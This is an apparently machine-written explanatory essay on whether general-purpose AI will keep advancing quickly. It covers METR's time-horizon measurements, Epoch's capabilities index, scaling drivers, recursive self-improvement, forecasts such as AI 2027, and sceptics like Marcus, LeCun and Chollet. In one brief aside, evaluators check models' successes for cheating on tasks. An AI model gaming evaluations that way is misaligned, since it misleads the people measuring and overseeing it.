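# Will general-purpose AI keep advancing rapidly over the next few years?

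## The question and how the pace of AI progress is measured

General-purpose AI means AI models that can do many kinds of tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. By most measures these models have improved quickly since about 2019, and experts disagree about what happens next. In 2023 a group of governments commissioned a scientific review of the subject, the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025. Its forerunner, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), records that some experts thought capabilities might advance slowly, others rapidly, and others extremely rapidly.

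*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) describes three plausible paths to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for instance because developers run short of data or energy. It could continue at current rates if companies keep enlarging their training runs and improving their algorithms, and hit no hard limit before 2030. Or it could accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. According to the report, there is little agreement among experts on which path is most likely.

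The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) turned these paths into four scenarios for the same report, splitting the slow path into a stall and a slowdown. If progress stalls, the AI of 2030 does many tasks that take people hours but still needs detailed prompting and review. The OECD's historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. If progress slows, AI becomes a useful assistant that remembers things and corrects some of its own errors but cannot robustly learn new skills. The parallel is antibiotics, where researchers ran out of easy discoveries. If progress continues, AI does many month-long professional tasks on a computer with only high-level direction, and the parallel is the steady doubling of computing power on chips. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive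 work and pursues broad strategic goals by itself. The parallel is DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially once new methods arrived.

### Terms, and what "pace" refers to

The arguments for and against each path depend on how developers build the models. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. A verifiable task is one whose result a computer can check quickly and automatically, such as code with tests or a formal proof. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while answering. Reasoning models use some of it to reason at length before they reply. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, released or not. AGI, artificial general intelligence,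 is loosely AI that matches people at most cognitive work, but definitions vary so much that a forecast of AGI means little unless one knows which definition it uses.

Reinforcement learning suits verifiable tasks because its reward depends on telling success from failure. That is easy in coding and mathematics, where reinforcement learning has driven large gains. It is much harder where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the choice of a new research direction as an example.

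"Pace" here means how quickly the best models become able to do harder things. Adoption can move at a different speed. Bengio and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, whereas diagnostic systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration and staff training. Slow uptake in hospitals is therefore weak evidence that models have stopped improving, and a chatbot can gain users very fast while the model behind it barely changes.

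### METR's time horizon

Most benchmarks give a percentage score, which is awkward for measuring pace because scores stop at 100% and a rise from 40% to 60% on one test is not obviously comparable to the same rise on another. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

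1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can score. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an estimate.
2. A model attempts the same tasks as an agent, which means that surrounding software lets it use tools and work through many steps. It gets six independent runs at each task, and human reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
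3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve of the probability of success against the logarithm of human time, high for short tasks and low for long ones.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The point at which it crosses 80% is its 80% time horizon.

One of the longer tasks is to write custom graphics-chip code for a program that deals with trade executions, while preserving all of the program's existing functions. This takes human programmers about eight hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

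The curve gives the probability of success as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*), where *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the probability is one half, whatever *k* is. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the method, found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which puts *k* at about 0.86. On that curve, a model with a 40-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of completing an 8-hour task and about a 12% chance of completing a 400-hour one. A model is therefore reliable only on tasks much shorter than its headline 50% horizon.

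Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an eight-hour time horizon does not mean that the AI works for eight hours. Nor does it mean that AI can do every job made up of eight-hour days, or any particular share of jobs. METR gives three reasons. First, the human timings resemble those of a new hire or outside contractor, who lacks the background knowledge of someone already on the project. Second, the tasks come mainly from software and related fields, and horizons in other fields may differ by orders of magnitude. Third, most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and agents do worse as tasks get messier.

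Even within the suite, a horizon averages over very uneven abilities. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on the first version of the suite. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR also excludes bulk work from its idea of a long task. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people, or many copies of a model, could split them up. A long task in METR's sense is closer to debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

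### The trend so far

Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a frontier model at the time, at around 50 minutes. They found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024. According to Understanding AI, GPT-2, from 2019, managed tasks of about two seconds, while GPT-5, from 2025, managed tasks of around three hours, 5,400 times as long. That is a little over twelve doublings in six and a half years.

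In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its measurements, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The often-quoted four-month figure comes from this version, which put the doubling time for models since 2023 at 131 days. Over the whole period from 2019 to 2025 it was still 196 days, or about seven months. Both figures are correct. Roughly half of the difference comes from looking at a more recent period, since the old tasks already gave 165 days for models since 2023. Most of the rest comes from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. METR therefore describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

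METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did poorly on some of the new tasks that require a lot of judgment, but the exponential trend held. Citing the news outlet The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months and reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

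The figures support a break around 2023 or 2024, after which horizons grew markedly faster. The sequence of seven, four and 3.6 months is not quite a steady acceleration, because version 1.1 already showed a doubling time of 89 days, about three months, for models since 2024.

### How far to trust the numbers

Horizon estimates for the most capable individual models have become very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference equal to well over a year of progress at 131 days per doubling.

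The cause is a shortage of long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in version 1.1, only 31 took humans eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The other 26 lengths are estimates. Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Finding the point where a model succeeds half the time requires many tasks that it fails, and few such tasks were left. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable.

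Cotra, who works at METR, has a deeper worry that the horizon may stop measuring anything distinct once tasks take several weeks. Nobody can usefully split up the debugging of one failing test, but a month-long software project divides fairly well into pieces, and a year-long one nearly always does. If agents can manage the division, one that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make continuous progress on projects of any size, so a longer horizon would add nothing distinct. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because teams do better when every member understands the larger aim, not just their own task.

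The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. If every human time were too long by the same factor, every model's horizon would shift by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried uncertainty about the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

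Equal ratios of human time may not represent equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 entered the version 1.1 record at under four minutes, within this flat range, so some of the fast growth measured from 2023 probably reflects the uneven scale. The objection applies less to recent models, whose horizons are far beyond 30 minutes.

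### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, combines many ordinary benchmarks into a single score for a model's general ability. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that lets examiners compare students who took different exams. The method estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and gives each model the ability score that best explains its results. A model can therefore have a score without having taken every test, and the scale can continue after the best models score near the maximum on an old benchmark. However, a point on the scale has no natural meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but those scores can't be converted into hours of work.

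The ECI can still show whether progress has changed speed, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that it has. The study fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and tested how well each predicted later ones. For the ECI, a mathematics index and the logarithm of METR's horizon, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

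A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. However, it also has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. Epoch AI adds that the three accelerating measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. The speed-up since 2024 is well established in those fields but may be smaller in other kinds of work. METR tried to observe AI's effect on research inside one company, but its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published with most of its key evidence redacted.

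### Two years ahead at different rates

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in forecasts. If the frontier horizon is now 40 hours, the working week that Faisal reports, and keeps growing at a constant rate, in 24 months it will be 40 × 2^(24/*d*) hours, where *d* is the doubling time in months.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Horizon after 24 months | In human working time |
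|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019–2025 trend) | 3.4 | about 430 hours | about 11 weeks |
| 131 days (version 1.1, since 2023) | 5.6 | about 1,900 hours | about a year |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 6.7 | about 4,060 hours | about two years |

The fastest trend ends more than nine times higher than the slowest. An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon today is 20 hours, every result in the table halves, which is equivalent to a delay of seven months on the slowest trend and 3.6 months on the fastest, the time each takes to double.

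In January 2026, Cotra estimated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she set her own median guess at 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster. By early March, when Opus 4.6 had been measured at about 12 hours, she expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year. The horizon of a working week reported in November lies between her two guesses, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

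Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would grow from 40 hours to 160 hours, a working month, in 14 months, by early 2028. The OECD also describes AI completing month-long tasks in its 2030 scenario of continued rapid progress. However, that scenario involves successful work across many professions, while the projection is for a 50% chance of success on well-specified software tasks.

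## The case that progress will stay rapid or speed up

People who expect rapid progress to continue argue that developers have several ways of turning computing power into ability, so progress can continue at roughly its current rate even if one of them weakens. They also argue that progress could speed up, because AI systems are beginning to do AI research, which could make each generation of models arrive sooner than the last.

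### Four drivers of progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) lists four drivers of AI progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute and agent software. He argued in March 2025 that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

In pretraining, developers can use more computing power to train a larger model on more text. A model predicts the next line of a proof better if it can follow the proof, so better prediction tends to bring broader ability. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that prediction error falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. At that rate, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%. Each further 11% cut takes another tenfold increase, so steady gains from pretraining need exponentially growing compute.

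In reinforcement learning, more computing power lets a model make more attempts at a problem. Each attempt is another chance to find steps that work, and training then makes the model more likely to use those steps. Because the model generates its own training data this way, a shortage of human-written text matters less.

More inference compute lets a trained model reason for longer or try several approaches. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the model can recognise a correct answer, then *n* independent attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time would have a 92% chance of solving it within 50 attempts. Real gains are smaller, since attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons.

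Agent software lets a model use tools, keep notes, and divide a job among copies of itself. A model that can run its own code, read the error message and try again can make use of hours of computing time, much of which would be wasted without such software.

Some evidence suggests that when one driver of AI progress weakens, others can sustain it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which was released a year earlier. They stress that companies disclose little and that the estimate is very uncertain. If it is right, models improved quickly for a year without a substantially larger training run, while reasoning models were pulling ahead of other models.

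The four drivers are not fully independent, however, because all of them use computing power. A shortage of chips or electricity would hold back all four, so how fast the total supply of computing power grows matters more than whether any one method keeps working.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses three long-running trends to estimate growth in "effective compute", the computing power that older algorithms would have needed to get the same result. Each year, computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold annual increase. Three more years at that rate would bring a thousandfold increase.

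If spending stopped growing, the other two trends would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 62% of the full rate. The true figure would probably be lower, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running more experiments, which also need hardware.

It is much less certain how much a thousandfold increase would improve AI's abilities. Genewein and colleagues note that progress would be slow if each equal gain in ability needed exponentially more compute, and exponential if ability grew in proportion to compute. They do not claim to know which holds. They are more confident about cost, and expect the computing cost of a fixed AI task to fall at least fourfold a year even if spending does not grow. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Work that only the largest companies can now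 afford would become cheap even if the best models stopped improving.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. In ordinary exponential growth, ability *A* grows in proportion to itself, d*A*/d*t* = *kA*, and every doubling takes the same time. If more capable AI makes research faster, then *k* rises as *A* rises. In a simple version, *k* is proportional to *A*, so d*A*/d*t* = *cA*² for some constant *c*, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

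Genewein and colleagues call this pattern hyperbolic growth. Nothing in the physical world grows this way for long, and they expect practical limits to bend the curve into an S-shape well before it reaches infinity. They add that nobody knows where those limits lie for AI research. If the argument is right, progress will accelerate for a while, but how long that will last and what level it will reach are unknown.

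That period may not begin at all. Better AI makes researchers more productive, but discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Growth accelerates only if productivity rises faster than the difficulty of making new discoveries.

Bottlenecks are also a problem, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) acknowledges. As AI takes over some research tasks, the tasks it does worst take up more of the remaining time. If AI makes half the work on a project ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. Computing power for experiments is another limit, and OpenAI expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

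### What the leading developers expect

OpenAI has set the most specific target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had met its earlier goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the automated researcher would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. This involves the part of the job that AI has taken over least, since people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and high-level planning is a minimal share of what its agents produce.

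OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks continued rapid progress is likely and worries about how to achieve it safely. Kahn reports that he expects progress to depend increasingly on how well companies can monitor their models, and that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, takes a similar position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer and that companies should improve their models more slowly, but added that progress would still seem fast. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before.

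Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, shortened his AGI forecast during 2026. In June he expected AGI in three to five years, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). By October he expected it in two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029. His definition of AGI is demanding because it requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test is to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*, 2026).

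OpenAI's date and Hassabis's conflict less than they seem to, because an automated AI researcher could exist well before a system that meets Hassabis's definition. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive before either date, as soon as 2027.

These companies need investors, which is a reason to discount their optimism. But wanting to impress investors does not easily explain why Amodei and Pachocki ask the whole industry to slow down. Critics explain these calls by saying that established companies benefit from rules that burden newcomers, and Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of this motive.

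### *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*

Two widely read forecasts derive dates from these arguments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He estimated that hardware and algorithms each increased effective compute by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. Together, these gains match the tenfold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues use. He also counted gains from turning chatbots into agents.

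In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner compared the progress of AI models between 2019 and 2023 to going from a preschooler to a clever high-school student. He argued that a second jump of that size would make it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies might then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. However, the school-age comparison can't be measured the way the trend in effective compute can. A model can prove theorems that no high-school student could follow and still fail at an office task that a student would manage, so counting orders of magnitude of effective compute does not show when AI will be able to do a whole job.

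*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. It begins with unreliable agents in mid-2025. Late that year, OpenBrain builds data centres for a model trained with 200 times the computing power of GPT-4. During 2027, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence. The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which developers slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for these advances, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought the advances as likely as not, were somewhat later.

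The best-known criticism of the timelines model behind the scenario came in June 2025 from a blogger who writes as titotal. The model gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months, all the doublings together take *d*/(1 − 0.9) = 10*d* months. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 seconds. Titotal objected that the forecasters had little evidence for this shape, which largely determined the result, and had circulated a graph that did not match their model.

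Eli Lifland, a co-author, conceded several errors and corrected the model but defended the shape of the curve. He argued that someone who can finish a one-year project needs few new skills to finish a two-year one, so later doublings should be easier. Lifland and Kokotajlo have since confirmed the error in the graph. Early in 2026, METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central path, but only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the graph. The match with the central path does not settle the dispute, because the first few doublings on an accelerating curve look much like steady exponential growth.

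Titotal's point about sensitivity has largely held up. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) themselves list the disagreement over the curve's shape among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. They have added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

A simplified version of the speed-up method uses Kokotajlo's median estimates that AI now makes programmers 2 times as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every 5 months, and that full automation of coding corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so coding would be fully automated in May 2028. If AI now made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, roughly his lower bound, the date would move to spring 2030.

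In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, were behind. The scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. In July, with more data, they revised the overall figure to about 75%. Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90% in August.

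At 65% of the scenario's pace, an event it placed 24 months after publication would take 37 months, arriving in May 2028 instead of April 2027. At 75%, it would arrive around the end of 2027. The scenario was therefore too fast by months to about a year for its near-term events. The grade covers only the part of the scenario that has already happened, and the sharpest acceleration comes later.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had pushed their forecasts later by the start of 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved these dates about a year and a half earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% range still ran from June 2027 to October 2070,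 and all of these dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

### The forecasting record

Todd compared forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders expected advances somewhat too early, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

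Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a survey that Todd joined in August 2025. The table also includes two results from other surveys.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
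| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| An unsolved mathematics problem of Millennium Prize class | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% by the end of 2025 (survey median) | 81% |

Todd's forecasts were higher than most people's, but he still didn't expect AI to score 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. He gives two reasons for guessing too low. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that on an exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

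The mathematics forecast was the furthest off. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. A December 2024 survey had asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a problem of this kind, and their median date was about 28 years later than the proof. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

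This record is limited evidence for several reasons. Todd had already argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he chose which forecasts to review. The largest misses are in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Lifland and Kokotajlo also point out that forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified.

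Todd's rule of thumb is that company leaders' goals take one to three times as long as planned. When OpenAI published its September update, its goal of an automated researcher was 18 months away. If the rule holds, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. However, the rule comes from short forecasts and may not hold over several years.

Surveys about more distant milestones are harder to use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the technology, but a gap of 69 years suggests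 that many respondents did not have a consistent picture of either event. Rewording a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

Forecasts made by different methods have moved to earlier dates over the same period. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI fell from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* In 2020 Cotra estimated a median of about 2050 for transformative AI by comparing the computing power developers could afford with estimates of what training it would need, based partly on the human brain. She moved her median to 2040 shortly before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and a year after the launch she gave about 2036 for AI that could do nearly all remote jobs.

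Some people have repeatedly predicted AGI too early. Elon Musk, for example, said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In April 2024 he expected AI smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025, or within two years. Both deadlines passed without such a system, and in January 2026 he moved his prediction to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest.

Such errors predate chatbots by decades. The anonymous *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) includes one by Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The archive collects only failed predictions, so it cannot show how often optimists are wrong. But Simon, Minsky and Musk all predicted machines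 that match or exceed people in general ability, whereas the forecasters who underestimated AI mostly predicted results on particular tests. Hassabis is also predicting general ability, so the recent record supports his date less strongly than it supports further rapid gains in mathematics and code.

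## The case that progress will slow

Simon, Minsky and Musk expected general ability too soon. Many sceptics think today's methods will never produce it, however much computing power developers add. Others make narrower claims about how models learn, how people measure progress, and how often progress has seemed to stall.

### What language models may lack

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that large language models (LLMs) handle cases that resemble their training data but become unreliable on cases that don't. More data therefore helps only to a degree. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he calls this unreliability their most important weakness. He proposes combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A rule such as *x* + 0 = *x* holds for every number, including ones nobody has tried it on. In an interview with Communications of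 the ACM, he cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, as an example of this "neurosymbolic" approach.

One of Marcus's favourite pieces of evidence is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 disks need 1,023. In 2025 researchers at Apple found that reasoning models solved small stacks but failed completely on larger ones, and Marcus defends this result in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. The rules are the same at every size, so a system that understood them should be able to solve larger stacks too. However, writing out a thousand moves also tests whether a model can avoid slips over a long output, and a model that can run code can solve the puzzle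 with a short program. The objection is therefore stronger against a language model alone than against an agent with tools.

In December 2024, Marcus also made a public bet on AI progress with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by then. Seven are tasks such as following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and turning written proofs into a form that a computer can check. The other three are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage can't win unless AI does at least one of those three.

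Brundage stakes $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, with the money going to charity. On those terms, Brundage needs at least a 20/22 chance of winning, or about 91%, to break even on average. The bet is still open, and a panel of judges will settle it. In January 2025, forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, but that was before most of the advances described here.

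Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, which is pursuing an alternative to LLMs. He argues that intelligence needs a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action. A system with such a model can predict the results of different sequences of actions and choose the sequence that best fits its goal. LLMs learn to predict text instead. LeCun wants to train world models on video, audio and other sensory data, and he called the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence "complete BS", according to Brown University (2026).

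He often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes of visual data, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model.

In 2023 LeCun also argued that errors must accumulate as an LLM writes. If each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability *e* of sending the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With a 1% error rate and 1,000 tokens, that probability is about 0.004%. Reasoning models have since achieved better results by writing more, often thousands of tokens before they answer. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one, but reasoning models can correct their mistakes.

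LeCun remains skeptical of LLMs. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that in July he called them "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as industrial video, and pointed to the lack of domestic robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere. "Useless" goes too far, since leading models can interpret images and video, but his argument about the physical world is harder to dismiss than his argument about text. He also has a commercial interest in it, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion.

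### ARC-AGI and learning new tasks

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, distinguishes skill from the ability to acquire new skills. A program can become very good at chess by playing millions of games, but this shows little about how well it would handle a new game. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests therefore use unfamiliar puzzles that require very little prior knowledge. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

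ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines the human baseline for each level as the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, in tests on about 500 members of the public.

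ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores for 2026:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September 2 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
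| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The scores partly support Chollet's distinction. Inkling 2 Small nearly matches the leaders on the first version but fails almost completely on the third, so skill at one kind of puzzle does not necessarily carry over to another. But the best models' scores on the third version rose from 7.8% to nearly 100% in under two months.

ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games, but GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In an assessment that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world. The action count also leaves out everything a model learned in training. *Even Babies Are Still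 Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that babies still learn language much faster and more efficiently than LLMs.

Astra's method also bears on Marcus's and LeCun's arguments. While playing, Astra invented a compact, algebra-like notation for objects, rules and plans. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes Marcus calling it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build symbolic world models. Marcus has a point about the value of symbols, but Astra's invention counts against the view that designers must build them in. It also counts against LeCun's claim that LLMs cannot model a world and plan in it, at least for simple, abstract worlds.

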